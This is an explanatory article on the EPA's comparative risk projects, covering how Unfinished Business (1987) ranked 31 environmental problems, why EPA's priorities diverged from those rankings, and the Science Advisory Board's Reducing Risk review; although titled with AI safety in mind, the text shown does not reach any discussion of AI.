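# EPA's comparative risk projects, the gap between ranked risks and priorities, and what they suggest for AI safety

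## What is comparative risk assessment, and why did EPA turn to it?

Comparative risk assessment, also called comparative risk analysis or risk ranking, means ranking many different problems by the harm each is likely to cause, to help set priorities. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the method known in 1987, when its staff compared the damage done by 31 problems, including indoor radon, pesticide residues, oil spills and global warming. States, cities and the agency's regional offices then ran their own versions. Konisky (1999), in *Comparative Risk Projects*, notes that the term can also refer more narrowly to comparing two well-defined risks, such as the cancer risks from two pesticides. EPA wanted to compare a wide range of unlike problems with a budget in mind.

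### Nine laws and no common scale

President Nixon created EPA in 1970 by merging pollution offices from several federal departments. The agency sets pollution standards, and the states issue most permits and do most of the enforcement. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed EPA's management in the late 1980s. According to GAO's *Protecting Human Health and the Environment Through Improved Management* (1988), EPA had about $5 billion a year and over 14,000 work-years of staff time. Most of the money went to building sewage treatment plants and cleaning up toxic waste sites, which left about $1.5 billion for everything else.

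EPA administered nine major laws, covering outdoor air, surface water, drinking water, ocean dumping, pesticides, toxic chemicals, hazardous waste, abandoned waste sites (Superfund) and uranium mill tailings. Each law had its own test for how much risk was too much. Parts of the Clean Air Act required a standard that protected health and barred EPA from considering cost. Other provisions called for the best available control technology. The pesticide law required EPA to weigh risks against benefits, while the federal food law could hold the same pesticide to a zero-risk standard. Different EPA offices sometimes wrote separate risk assessments of the same substance, as they did for dioxin and asbestos.

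The laws also set deadlines. A 1985 count that GAO cites found 328, and Congress added more afterwards. Over 90 congressional committees and subcommittees shared oversight of the agency.

*Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987), by the director of EPA's Office of Policy Analysis, gives the fullest inside account of what this did to planning. In theory, an environmental agency lists its opportunities to reduce harm, ranks them, and works down the list until the money runs out. EPA could not do this. Its laws required more than its budget could deliver and gave no guidance on which goals to drop. Congress held it to account for every goal it missed, and neither Congress nor a homeowner living near a waste dump accepted "we were working on something more important" as an excuse.

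Budgeting made matters worse, because managers argued over small increases and cuts without examining each program's much larger base budget. Gutenson, an EPA analyst writing in *Comparative Risk* in 1997, recalls a former boss who compared the process to rowing a boat facing backwards. Each year the staff started with last year's budget and asked what would happen with five percent more or less.

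Established programs had an advantage in these arguments that had little to do with the size of the problem. They had employees and outside supporters with a stake in them, and years of monitoring data and engineering studies to justify the next request, while the case for a program on a newly discovered hazard was mostly uncertain. Morgenstern described EPA's priorities as a sum of decisions that each program had made for itself. Managers rarely compared programs to see which gave the better return.

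This had mattered less in 1970, when the worst pollution was soot, smoke and raw sewage. By the mid-1980s those problems had shrunk, and the list had grown to include indoor radon, acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming. EPA Administrator Lee Thomas said in *Environmental Risk*, the November 1987 issue of EPA Journal, that the last five percent of pollution control is usually the most difficult and costly, and that the same money might do more good elsewhere. EPA also had less to spend. By GAO's figures, its average budget in 1984–87, excluding sewage grants and Superfund, was 15 percent lower in real terms than in 1978–81. Thomas's successor, William Reilly, later compared EPA to someone playing the video game Space Invaders, firing everything it had at each new issue that appeared on the screen. Minard's *A focus on risk* quotes the remark in explaining why states also took up the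 method.

EPA had reason to look across its programs because pollutants removed from water or air have to go somewhere. Equipment that cleans sewage or smoke leaves a sludge that may be toxic, so a water program can meet its target by passing a problem to the land program. EPA's founders had hoped for an integrated approach in 1970 but lacked both the science and the legal basis for one. In 1983 Administrator William Ruckelshaus started a project to draft a single environmental statute, but five years later EPA still had no plans to send Congress a bill. The agency could, however, try to build a common measure of risk without waiting for new legislation.

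### Risk, assessment and management

Risk here means the potential for harm from a substance, technology or activity. A pollutant's risk depends on how toxic it is and how much of it people or wildlife take in. EPA Journal defines *risk assessment* as the scientific work of estimating that risk from facts and assumptions. *Risk management* is deciding what to do, based on that estimate as well as cost, technical feasibility, the law and public concern.

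A case from Mill Creek, Montana, shows the difference between risk assessment and risk management. A copper smelter had left arsenic and other metals in the small town's dust. As part of the assessment, EPA staff had to work out, among other things, how much soil a child swallows in a year of play, and laboratory tests found raised arsenic levels in the urine of pre-school children. Managers then compared the cost of removing millions of tons of soil with the cost of moving the residents, and chose to move them.

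EPA could compare cancer regulations across programs because it routinely calculated what a proposed regulation would cost per cancer case avoided, and it applied a similar cut-off from one regulation to the next. But these figures were uncertain. Most of the evidence came from animals given doses hundreds or thousands of times higher than people normally encounter, so analysts needed a formula to estimate the effects of lower doses. Robert Barnard, who gave the industry view in EPA Journal, wrote that the choice of formula could change the result by a factor of up to ten million. Industry had an interest in stressing this uncertainty, but Ellen Silbergeld of the Environmental Defense Fund was also dissatisfied. She complained in the same issue that years had gone into disputes over whether formaldehyde and dioxin cause cancer, while their clearer effects on the immune system got little attention.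 Analysts agreed on counting economic damage in dollars, but they had no agreed unit for health harms other than cancer or for harm to ecosystems.

### What a ranking of risks leaves out

A *risk ranking* orders problems by the size of their risk, while a *priority ranking* orders them by which should get additional effort first. Suppose one problem kills 1,000 people a year and another kills 100. With $10 million, an agency could prevent five deaths from the larger problem or 40 from the smaller. The larger problem ranks first by risk, but the smaller should rank first by priority because the same money would prevent more deaths.

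Two more terms describe why the lists differ. *Tractability*, which EPA's staff called "controllability", is how far available means can reduce a risk at acceptable cost. *Marginal risk reduction* is the harm that the next unit of money or effort would prevent, which in the example is five deaths or 40.

EPA's radiation office estimated that radon caused 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, a very large number by the agency's standards. But radon seeps into private houses from the soil, and EPA had no legal authority over it there. The agency could publish booklets and encourage people to test their homes, but early evidence on whether such campaigns worked was discouraging. An administrator cannot decide from the death toll alone how much to spend on booklets. There was a long argument over whether rankings of this sort should guide spending at all.

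A ranking also depends on whether it measures *residual risk*, which remains with present controls in place, or *inherent risk*, which would exist without them. For example, national levels of lead in the air fell by 67 percent between 1975 and 1983, largely because refiners were taking lead out of gasoline. A residual ranking counts only the harm from the lead still in the air, while an inherent ranking also counts the harm that would return if the controls lapsed. EPA chose residual risk in 1987 because it wanted to know what work remained. The choice suits that purpose, but a low rank may then mean that a program is working and still needs its funding.

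### How to build a ranking

Every comparative risk project has three parts, on Konisky's account:

- The *problem list* sets out what the participants will compare, typically about two dozen items. Each item is a *problem area*, such as indoor radon or abandoned hazardous waste sites.
- The *criteria* say what kinds of harm count and in what units. EPA's 1987 criteria covered cancer, other health effects, ecological damage and *welfare effects*, the agency's term for damage to property, materials, crops, visibility and recreation.
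- The *ranking* is the process by which participants turn the evidence into an order, either numbered or in bands such as high, medium and low.

Drawing up the list is harder than it sounds because one can divide pollution by substance, by source, by route or by who it harms, and a list that mixes these will count some harms twice. Particles from truck exhaust, for example, could appear under particulates, motor vehicles and outdoor air.

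The process can also be set out as a sequence. Jones, in *Can Comparative Risk Be Used to Develop Better Environmental Decisions?*, draws on experience with state and local projects to give four steps:

1. Define sharply the problem or problems that pose the risks.
2. State the values that will serve as criteria.
3. Use technical expertise to evaluate each problem against each criterion.
4. Combine the results into a single measure, so that one problem can stand above another.

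Only the third step is mainly a job for scientists. To compare abandoned waste sites with indoor air pollution, for example, somebody has to decide before the analysis starts whether a serious hazard to the few people living beside a dump outweighs a slighter one to nearly everyone who spends time indoors. Toxicologists can't settle that by measurement. The fourth step is harder still, because it requires weighing different kinds of harm against each other. Morgenstern asked whether people care more about a low risk of birth defects in future generations or about more stomach illness now, and whether fish kills matter more than failed breeding among birds. He answered that nobody at EPA knew, and that perfect estimates of each risk would not help. EPA's 1987 project therefore kept its four types of risk separate and did not try to add them up.

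Minard, who ran Vermont's project, accepted that the method begins with science and ends with something much more political. He defended it by arguing that officials set priorities every day anyway, often with little information and without choosing their criteria. That is a fair reply to anyone who rejects ranking because it involves judgment, but it doesn't settle whose judgment should count.

### Trials in five places

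EPA tried comparing risks locally before it tried nationally. Its Integrated Environmental Management Projects were meant to use numerical risk estimates to set priorities across air, water and land, identify controls that merely moved pollution around, and give local officials a method they could keep using. The Philadelphia project began in 1982, and those in Baltimore and California's Santa Clara Valley began in 1983. Denver's was still at an early stage in 1987. Gutenson also lists a project in West Virginia's Kanawha Valley, but GAO does not.

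The Santa Clara project grew out of the discovery in 1981 that an underground tank at a San Jose semiconductor plant was leaking an industrial solvent. The regional water board told other firms to investigate their own storage and waste systems, and they found hundreds more contaminated sites. The pollution had reached dozens of drinking-water wells, and residents feared that the water was causing birth defects when EPA proposed the project. EPA's analysts narrowed the general alarm about groundwater to a concern for people who drew from small private wells. They also drew attention to smog from cars, which few had been worrying about. But they could not establish whether the solvent caused birth defects, through either laboratory tests or epidemiology. Nancy Ianni, a city council member, and Keith Hinman, EPA's project manager, reported in EPA Journal that local participants found the studies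 slow, hard to follow and more uncertain than they had hoped.

The projects cost over $1 million each, largely because they collected and modeled their own data. According to Gutenson, cancer was the only health effect they studied, so Santa Clara's unsuccessful attempt to study birth defects looks like an exception. The local committees that EPA set up usually dissolved once a project ended, but in Santa Clara, local governments put up money for a permanent council on toxic chemicals.

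Reviewers liked the concept better than the execution. In July 1987 the Science Advisory Board (SAB), EPA's panel of outside scientists, criticized the projects for poorly documented assumptions and haphazard peer review. EPA's own evaluators judged the scientific basis of the Baltimore project weak. Some of the Baltimore participants told GAO that the issues their project chose for further work reflected the participating agencies' existing programs and interests more than any real comparison across air, water and land.

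EPA nevertheless took an encouraging lesson from the trials. According to Gutenson, the analysis was often not credible enough to support a decision about a specific pollutant, but it was always credible enough to set priorities among problems. The source for this is a 1988 memorandum from the EPA office responsible for the projects, so "always" may be an exaggeration, and the complaint from Baltimore suggests otherwise. The reasoning is still plausible, because setting a legal limit for a solvent requires a fairly exact estimate of its effects, while rough figures may be enough to show that one problem is much bigger than another. If so, staff could compare problems across the whole country using data already in the files, without years of new monitoring.

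### The request of 1986

Thomas had been pressing for something like this since 1985, when he said in a speech that EPA could not meet its goals without "measurable risk management integrated across environmental media". In 1986 he asked the agency to compare the risks from all the major environmental problems, given the controls already in place. He said that, with limited resources, it might be wise to address the problems posing the greatest risks to society first. About 75 career managers and experts from across EPA's programs did the comparison. EPA's *Unfinished Business*, published in February 1987, reported that the agency's priorities followed public opinion more closely than they followed the experts' own ranking.

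## How did Unfinished Business rank 31 environmental problems, and what did it find?

The project formally began in May 1986 after several months of planning, and the ranking took about nine months. The staff split into four work groups covering cancer, other health effects, ecology and welfare. Each group ranked the problems by residual risk.

### The list and the work groups

Unfinished Business listed 31 problem areas, most of which corresponded to existing programs or laws. Morgenstern wrote that his office wanted the areas to match the decisions EPA makes about its programs. The staff also included problems that belonged mainly to other agencies, such as chemicals in consumer products and workplaces, and some that EPA had no clear legal authority over, such as indoor air pollution.

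The list still had overlaps. Chemicals seeping from a dump into a town's wells, for example, could count under hazardous waste, drinking water or both. The rankings also depended on how the list divided the problems. EPA sets national standards for a few widespread "criteria" air pollutants, including ozone, lead and particulate matter. These ranked only 22nd for cancer, largely because the cancer group had counted carcinogenic particles and vapors under a separate item, hazardous air pollutants. The group noted that criteria pollutants would have ranked considerably higher with a different boundary between the two.

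The groups did no new research. The cancer group, for instance, gathered risk assessments that EPA's programs had already written, summarized them on data sheets, met to argue over the order, and circulated a draft ranking until its members agreed. Morgenstern called the method "systematically generating informed judgments". He had expected more analysis and less judgment, but the data were worse than the staff had hoped. The groups for ecology and non-cancer health effects had to improvise their methods. The project also had to settle ground rules, such as whether harm in the distant future should count for less than harm today.

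### What the staff left out

Morgenstern listed four things that the project deliberately ignored:

- *Controllability*, the staff's word for tractability.
- *Qualitative features* that matter to the public, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it is familiar, and whether it falls fairly.
- *Benefits* to society from the activity that causes the risk.
- *Mandate*: whether the law or the public had asked EPA to deal with the problem.

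Unfinished Business left out controllability mainly because the project was already enormous. Another reason, according to Morgenstern, was that nobody could then read the results directly as recommended priorities, so the managers taking part had less to fear for their own programs.

The ecology group did not fully keep to this rule. In its summary table, it noted how hard each type of damage would be to control, and it said large-scale damage was of greater concern for "both ecological and control reasons". Difficulty of control would normally lower a problem's priority, but here it seems to have raised the ranking of global problems.

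### Two problems, from data to rank

The cancer group's basic calculation combined a substance's potency (the added lifetime chance of cancer per unit of exposure) with the number of people exposed and the size of their dose. The group sorted the problems into five categories, then numbered them within each category. It ranked problems by the total number of cases in the population, and flagged those that put a few people at very high risk without ranking on that basis. The evidence behind two neighboring lines of the table could be very different, as it was for indoor radon and abandoned hazardous waste sites.

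Radon's decay products lodge in the airways and irradiate them. EPA had direct evidence of the effect in people, from studies of lung cancer among miners, so its analysts did not have to extrapolate from animals. EPA's cancer appendix sets out the steps:

1. The analysts measured exposure in working-level months, a unit that combines the concentration of decay products with the time spent breathing them. From the studies of miners they concluded that each unit raised a person's existing chance of lung cancer by 1 to 4 percent.
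2. They adjusted this for the general population, who breathe less air than working miners, and for the different shape of children's lungs. The range became roughly 0.6 to 2.4 percent.
3. They applied it to the average level of radon in American homes, which they had extrapolated from the homes already monitored. The result was 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancers a year.

The calculation assumed that harm was proportional to exposure, with no safe level. It also assumed that radon multiplies a person's existing cancer risk, so the same exposure adds far more risk for a smoker. Under that model, smoking also helped cause the great majority of radon-induced cancers. EPA's staff thought the evidence for the model was strong but not conclusive.

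The top of the final range is four times the bottom, the same spread as in the risk factor, so the range appears to leave out uncertainty about the average radon level in homes. EPA's staff acknowledged that this average was uncertain and said that estimates of it had been rising as monitoring spread.

For abandoned waste sites, the staff had to build a national figure from a small sample. They collected documents on 35 sites in the Superfund cleanup program, 20 of which gave a numerical cancer risk from ground water, and they chose six chemicals to represent the rest. They then worked as follows:

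1. *Sites.* EPA expected its inventory to reach 25,000 sites, of which 1,800 would be bad enough for the Superfund priority list. Experience suggested that two-thirds of the others posed no risk, which left about 7,700 lesser sites.
2. *People.* An average of 11,773 people used ground water within three miles of a priority-list site. The staff assumed that contamination could reach 10 percent of them, and half as many people at each lesser site. They put the national total at 6.8 million.
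3. *Individual risk.* For each chemical, they averaged the lifetime cancer risks in the site documents.
4. *Cases.* They multiplied these figures by the share of sites where the chemical occurred and divided by a 70-year lifetime.

Vinyl chloride can serve as an example. Laboratories had found it at 6.8 percent of the sites that EPA had sampled, and the best guess of the lifetime risk from drinking the water was one in ten. So

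6,800,000 × 0.068 × 0.1 ÷ 70 ≈ 660 cases a year,

which EPA gave as 650. The best guesses for all six chemicals add up to just over 1,000 cases, and the maximum estimates to about 3,200. More than half of the best-guess total comes from vinyl chloride, which appeared in the documents for only nine of the 35 sites.

The staff concluded that their assumptions "cast great doubt on the reliability of the numbers presented". They had picked the 35 sites because the documents were easy to get. All were on the priority list, so the calculation treated people exposed near lesser sites as being in equal danger. It also assumed that nobody would clean up a site. Those two assumptions would raise the estimate, but the calculation also left out risks by covering only six of the hundreds of chemicals found at such sites and only one route of exposure.

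The same appendix allows a partial check on the estimate for waste sites. Most of the estimated harm from waste sites came through drinking water, yet drinking water, assessed as a separate problem, was estimated to cause only 400 to 1,000 cases and ranked one place lower. The drinking-water estimate was based on contaminants that surveys had detected in public supplies, and most of the cases were due to radon and chlorination by-products. This suggests the estimate for waste sites was too high, although the surveys would miss people with private wells.

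Radon tied for first place, and abandoned waste sites came eighth, in the second of the five categories. The order between them looks reliable on these figures, since even the maximum estimate for waste sites is below the bottom of the range for radon. It's much harder to tell whether waste sites belonged eighth or, say, twelfth. Some members of the cancer group had not wanted to number the problems, because they thought it would suggest more accuracy than the data supported. The group compromised by printing the numbers with a warning against relying on small differences.

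### How judgment filled the gaps

Unlike radon, a single hazard that people had studied for years, most of the other problems were groups of chemicals, few of which anyone had tested. Morgenstern gave the example of hazardous air pollutants, which are toxic substances in outdoor air, other than the criteria pollutants, from sources such as factories, vehicles and waste plants. EPA had reasonably good data on about 30 of them, which together posed a moderately high health risk. Hundreds or even thousands more might qualify, with little or no data on any of them. These could add far more risk than the 30 did, or they could add little if EPA had studied the worst ones first.

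The cancer group started with about 50 chemicals that EPA's air office had chosen in an earlier screening exercise because they looked both potent and widespread. The group kept only those estimated to cause more than one cancer case a year. That left 20 substances or groups of substances, with an estimated total of 2,054 cases a year, and the group ranked hazardous air pollutants sixth for cancer risk. More than half of the original chemicals had dropped out, which is slight evidence that a few substances cause most of the harm. The largest estimate, 610 cases a year, was for a mixture of products of incomplete combustion, whose potency the analysts had estimated from one marker compound.

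The group on other health effects had even less evidence. It studied six hazardous air pollutants and guessed that they made up under 3 percent of the problem. In EPA's appendix on non-cancer risks, the group reports that four problems moved between "high" and "medium" depending on how it scaled up from the chemicals it had studied: hazardous air pollutants, pesticide residues on food, chemicals at work and chemicals in consumer products. It ranked all four high, partly because it had examined so little of each. It did not make the same allowance for factory and sewage discharges into rivers, though it had also studied little of that problem.

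The cancer ranking of workplace chemicals, which tied with radon for first place, depended even more on judgment. The group had estimates for only four substances (formaldehyde, methylene chloride, tetrachloroethylene and asbestos), adding up to about 250 cases a year, while workers might encounter more than 20,000 substances. It is reasonable to think that many of the others cause cancer too, but the group had to guess how many and how potent they are. Consumer products tied for fourth place on 100 to 135 estimated cases. If the group had ranked by estimated cases alone, both workplace chemicals and consumer products would have come below abandoned waste sites.

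The estimate for pesticide residues on food, which ranked third, was 6,000 cancer cases a year, extrapolated from seven pesticides that cause tumors in animals. The staff first calculated how many cancers those seven would cause if food contained the maximum residue the law allowed. That came to about 100,000 cases per pesticide over a lifetime. Other work suggested that people ate about a fiftieth as much, which reduced the figure to 2,000 per lifetime, or about 30 a year. The staff then multiplied by 200, their estimate of how many pesticides might cause cancer. They got that number by assuming that untested pesticides were about as likely to cause cancer as the tested ones.

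Uncertainty could also lower a problem's rank. The cancer group ranked ozone depletion seventh because it doubted the long-range projections of skin cancer, but said the problem would rank higher if the projections were right. The non-cancer group had an estimate that radon caused perhaps 200 cases a year of serious genetic damage and birth defects, which pointed to a high rank. It moved radon down to medium, partly because the estimate was uncertain and partly because genetic damage is closely related to cancer, which another group was covering.

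The participants said they were confident in the broad order. According to Morgenstern, many of the scientists found the leaps of judgment very disturbing at first but were satisfied by the end. This is better evidence of how the meetings went than of how accurate the results were. The cancer group conceded that different members might well have reached somewhat different conclusions, and the non-cancer group called its methods "rough and probably non-replicable". Its scientific assessments had not gone through outside peer review or public comment, and it asked that people use them only to set priorities.

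### The results by type of risk

For *cancer*, the six problems in the top category were workplace chemicals and indoor radon (tied for first); pesticide residues on food; other indoor air pollution and consumer products (tied for fourth); and hazardous air pollutants. People inhale the pollutants in all of these except pesticide residues. EPA had only a limited regulatory program for four of the six. The group found no cancer risk to assess for global warming, biotechnology or "other air pollutants", and it left two water problems unranked to avoid double counting.

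For *other health effects*, which ranged from mottled teeth to fatal poisoning, the staff scored representative chemicals on severity of effect, potency and exposure, then sorted the problems into three bands. Nine problems were high, nine medium and seven low, with six unranked. The group thought aggregate risk differed by a factor of roughly 100 or more from one band to the next. Drinking water ranked high, mainly because of disinfection by-products, lead pipes and disease-causing organisms. The group warned that these reasons, which generally did not include waste dumps, might surprise the public.

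The *ecology* group reworked the list into 22 problems, dropping some, such as indoor air pollution, that had little effect on ecosystems. A panel of outside scientists, convened by Cornell University's Ecosystems Research Center, helped it consider how severely each problem disrupted an ecosystem, over how wide an area, and how long recovery would take. EPA's ecological appendix places 19 problems in six groups. Ozone depletion and global warming are at the top because they could damage ecosystems worldwide, perhaps irreversibly. Mining and damage to aquatic habitats come next. The group admitted that a process based on discussion tends to favor problems that are already visible, but it did not think a more scientific analysis would change the order much.

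*Unfinished Business* ranked global warming, surface water pollution and physical damage to aquatic habitats relatively high for both welfare and ecology, and indoor radon and consumer products low for both.

The table below gives the ranks of some of the main problems on the other three types of risk.

| Problem area | Cancer (place) | Other health effects | Ecology (group, 1 = worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
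| Indoor radon | 1st (tied) | Medium | Not ranked |
| Workplace chemicals | 1st (tied) | High | Not ranked |
| Pesticide residues on food | 3rd | High | 3 (all pesticides) |
| Hazardous air pollutants | 6th | High | 4 |
| Ozone depletion | 7th | Medium | 1 |
| Abandoned hazardous waste sites | 8th | Low | 5 |
| Active hazardous waste sites | 13th | Low | 6 |
| Municipal non-hazardous waste sites | 16th | Medium | 5 |
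| Underground storage tanks | 19th | Low | 6 |
| Criteria air pollutants | 22nd | High | 3 |
| Accidental toxic releases | 25th | High | 5 |
| Global warming | None found | Unranked | 1 |

No problem ranked high on all four types of risk or low on all four, so a reader who cares most about cancer would have quite different priorities from one who cares most about ecosystems. Morgenstern named criteria air pollutants, ozone depletion and two kinds of pesticide risk as high on three types, or at least medium on all four. Problems involving ground water, including both kinds of hazardous waste site, consistently ranked medium or low.

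### Risk, effort and public opinion

EPA's staff then compared the rankings with what the agency was doing. Morgenstern published one list of relatively high-risk problems that received little effort and another of medium- or low-risk problems that received a lot. He gave no budget figures, so "effort" is the staff's broad description of EPA's programs.

Unfinished Business used national polls conducted by the Roper Organization between 1984 and 1986 to gauge public opinion. Frederick Allen, a member of the project and associate director of EPA's policy analysis office, published the public's ranking of 15 environmental risks in EPA Journal. The table combines that ranking with Morgenstern's lists.

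| Problem area | Risk, by staff ranking | EPA effort | Public concern (place out of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor radon | High | Low | No separate item |
| Other indoor air pollution | High | Low | Low (10th) |
| Ozone depletion | High | Low | No item |
| Global warming | High | Low | Low (15th) |
| Pesticides | High | Low | Medium (7th and 8th) |
| Consumer products | High | Low | Low (11th) |
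| Workplace chemicals | High | Low | Medium (6th) |
| Accidental toxic releases | High | Low | High (3rd, as chemical plant accidents) |
| Active hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High (1st, as chemical waste disposal) |
| Abandoned hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High (1st, as chemical waste disposal) |
| Underground storage tanks | Medium or low | High | No item |
| Municipal non-hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | No item |

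This comparison is the basis for the project's best-known finding, that EPA's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the staff's ranking. Public concern and EPA effort matched well for hazardous waste, where both were high, and for indoor air, consumer products and global warming, where both were low. Pesticides and workplace chemicals fell in between. Chemical accidents did not fit the pattern, with high concern but little effort. Four of the 12 problems had no item of their own in the polls, including radon, the most striking case of high risk and low effort. Allen rightly called the comparison "rough". It supports a general tendency, but nobody calculated how strong it was.

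Allen also disagreed with Morgenstern about accidental toxic releases. He listed them as medium or low risk and said the public worried about them more than the experts did. The two insiders could differ because the work groups ranked accidental releases 25th for cancer but put them in the high band for other health effects. The project never combined its four rankings, so an overall label depended on who was summarizing.

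The polls also showed that people distinguished between a national problem and a personal one. Some 76 percent called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" environmental problem, and the same share wanted more regulation of industrial toxic waste. But only 36 percent knew of toxic waste problems in their own community, and 16 percent thought any were close enough to threaten their own health. The staff reasoned similarly. Knowing how worried the public was, they had double-checked their rankings for waste sites and still found that the danger could be very serious in certain places but that relatively few people lived close enough to be affected.

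Allen thought the gap between public and expert rankings had two main causes. The public had less information than the staff, who had been surprised by some of their own findings. The staff had also set aside whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or under a person's own control, so the two groups were answering different questions. For example, a leaking dump is an intrusion with an obvious culprit and no benefit to the neighbors, while household products are familiar and useful. In the same issue, Thomas said he wanted the agency to explain risks better and also to keep these qualities in mind when shaping its programs.

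Morgenstern cautioned that the divergence between risks and priorities was "not necessarily inappropriate", because some residual risks were low as a result of EPA's own efforts. His example was industrial and municipal pollution of surface water. He did not extend this defense to hazardous and solid waste, where the risks appeared low even without a large past effort.

He strongly suspected that EPA should move resources toward the neglected high-risk problems, but acknowledged that nobody had analyzed the costs and controls to show that it should. GAO later attributed part of the mismatch to constraints in EPA's laws. The cancer group recommended that EPA next examine each problem to see whether it could take useful action, whether it had the mandate, and whether the improvement would be worth the money. But around the beginning of 1989, Reilly asked outside scientists to review the 1987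 report and compare the risks again using newer data. His request led to the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990).

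## What did the Science Advisory Board accept and reject in Reducing Risk?

Reilly asked the EPA Science Advisory Board (SAB) to check the 1987 rankings against newer data, merge them where possible, suggest ways to reduce the largest risks, and improve the methods for future rankings. Merging meant combining cancer with other health effects, and ecology with welfare, to produce one ranking for each pair. Reilly did not ask for a single ranking across health and ecology.

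The board normally reviewed finished scientific work and stayed away from policy. For this job it formed a committee of 39 people from universities, state government, industry and public interest groups. Raymond Loehr, a civil engineer at the University of Texas, and Jonathan Lash, Vermont's secretary of natural resources, co-chaired it. Its three subcommittees were Ecology and Welfare, led by the zoologist William Cooper; Human Health, led by the physician Arthur Upton; and Strategic Options, led by Alvin Alm.

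Alm had been involved in EPA's earlier work on ranking risks, which he describes in *Setting Environmental Priorities*, the March/April 1991 issue of EPA Journal. As EPA's deputy administrator in 1984, he had to find staff and money for a greatly enlarged hazardous waste program and had no method for deciding what to cut back. He told the policy office to study how EPA might set priorities by risk. The office found a wide disparity between risks and resources, but it had worked alone, and the program managers felt no commitment to the result. The office therefore included them in Unfinished Business. Frederick Allen, who had worked on that project, also coordinated the SAB committee's staff. Because of these ties, the committee's support for ranking in general is weaker evidence than an independent panel's would have been, but its criticisms are more convincing.

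### Faults in the 1987 list

The committee applauded EPA's staff for setting aside loyalties to their own programs, and it thought the comparison itself was more valuable than the accuracy of the rankings. Leslie Roberts, who obtained a draft of the report for Science, wrote that the committee found the 1987 conclusions not far off and that most of the problems that had looked bad then still did.

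*Reducing Risk* objects to the list of 31 items itself because it mixed pollutants, such as those in air or drinking water, with sources of pollution, such as mining waste, and groups of exposed people, such as workers and consumers. Most items were also so broad and included so many different substances that the committee saw no way to check their ranks rigorously.

Cooper told Science that dividing the problems to match EPA's programs "makes no damn scientific sense". The health subcommittee wanted EPA to start from particular toxic agents, or definable mixtures, and add up how much of each a person takes in from all sources. EPA's lead strategy, published in February 1991, took roughly this approach, covering old paint, city soil and dust, and drinking water together. Such an estimate is sounder but harder to turn into a budget, because several programs each control part of the problem.

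The committee also complained that the list left out loss of habitat and declining genetic diversity. This was a little unfair on habitat, since the 1987 ecology group had ranked physical damage to aquatic habitats near the top, but the group had no comparable item for forests and none for the loss of species. The SAB believed a meaningful ranking must include every serious environmental risk, whether or not a law or program exists to control it.

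Even with better categories, EPA would have lacked data, particularly on how much of each pollutant people take in. Nancy Kim, a member of the health subcommittee, reported in EPA Journal that industry used roughly 70,000 chemicals commercially, of which fewer than 10,000 had any data on health effects and about 100 had direct data from humans. Paul Lioy, an exposure scientist, added that EPA's research office spent only $6.7 million a year on measuring human exposure.

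The ecology subcommittee also rejected some of the economics behind the welfare rankings. Economists usually *discount* future losses, counting a dollar of damage later as less than a dollar now. At 5 percent a year, $1 billion of damage a century away counts as about $7.6 million today. *Reducing Risk* calls this inappropriate for irreplaceable natural resources. It also criticizes valuing nature by what people say they would pay for it, arguing that few would pay anything for plankton or fungi, though valuable ecosystems depend on both.

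### What the subcommittees would and would not rank

The ecologists were willing to rank and the health scientists were not, which according to Science led to "some tussles on the committee".

Mark Harwell, one of the ecologists, described their method in EPA Journal. They listed the types of ecosystem and divided environmental problems into types of stress. For each type of ecosystem, they judged the stresses on severity, extent and recovery time, the same criteria the 1987 ecology group had used. They then sorted the problems into high, medium and low bands, without ranking them within each band. They also considered problems that were not on the 1987 list.

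The health subcommittee did keep to the 1987 problems, but it doubted that anyone could rank health risks accurately with the data available. It named four areas where the evidence for a high rank was firmest and stopped there. These are the full lists in the main report:

| Band | Ecology and welfare | Human health |
|---|---|---|
| High | Habitat alteration and destruction; species extinction and loss of biological diversity; stratospheric ozone depletion; global climate change | Outdoor air pollutants; workers' exposure to chemicals in industry and agriculture; indoor pollution; pollutants in drinking water |
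| Medium | Herbicides and pesticides; toxic substances, nutrients, oxygen-depleting waste and cloudiness in surface waters; acid deposition; airborne toxics | No list |
| Low | Oil spills; groundwater pollution; radionuclides; acid runoff to surface waters; thermal pollution | No list |

The four health areas all involve large exposed populations, and each covers several hazards. Indoor pollution includes radon, tobacco smoke, combustion fumes, and solvents and pesticides from household products. Drinking water includes lead, chloroform and disease-causing organisms. Outdoor air includes both criteria and hazardous pollutants, so the 1987 division between them no longer mattered.

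Pesticide residues on food, which ranked third for cancer in 1987, were not on the list. The subcommittee thought that residues, and toxic chemicals in consumer products, might expose many people to significant harm, but found the data less robust. That seems right, given how much the 1987 estimate for residues relied on extrapolation.

Hazardous waste sites are also missing from the health column, but the SAB did not judge them a low risk to health in the main report. The health subcommittee had no low band to put them in, and it warned that more data might reveal further high risks. The nearest thing to a low rating is where the ecologists placed groundwater pollution, and that ranking concerns ecosystems and welfare. Many readers still took the omission to mean that the SAB had judged waste sites a low health risk. Representative Don Ritter, for example, wrote in EPA Journal that the board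 had "demonstrated" that solid waste posed a relatively low risk to health and the environment.

The ecologists followed the instruction to merge by producing one set of bands for ecology and welfare. The health group put cancer and other effects into one short list but admitted that it had no easy way to add them up.

### Duration, extent and the insurance premium

A conventional risk estimate is based on how many people or organisms a problem reaches and how likely and how severe the harm is. The EPA Science Advisory Board also wanted to give heavy weight to how long a problem lasts, including the time needed to reverse it, and how large an area it covers. It suggested that these two factors could guide a ranking even where other data were missing.

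The subcommittee put oil spills in the low band because their damage is usually temporary, while the damage from draining a wetland or changing the climate may be irreversible. All four problems in the high band are regional or global and slow to mitigate, and the subcommittee expected them to stay there even after the data improved.

The committee also argued that some risks are so serious, and recovery from them so slow, that society should pay to reduce them before the evidence is complete, as a kind of "insurance premium". Suppose, with invented figures, that a problem has a one in ten chance of being real. Acting now costs $1 billion, and if the problem is real, waiting for proof allows $30 billion of damage that early action would have prevented. The expected cost of waiting is $3 billion, so paying now is better, even though the spending will probably prove unnecessary. The case is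 stronger if the action has other benefits. Saving energy, for example, would slow the build-up of greenhouse gases and also clean the air and reduce oil imports.

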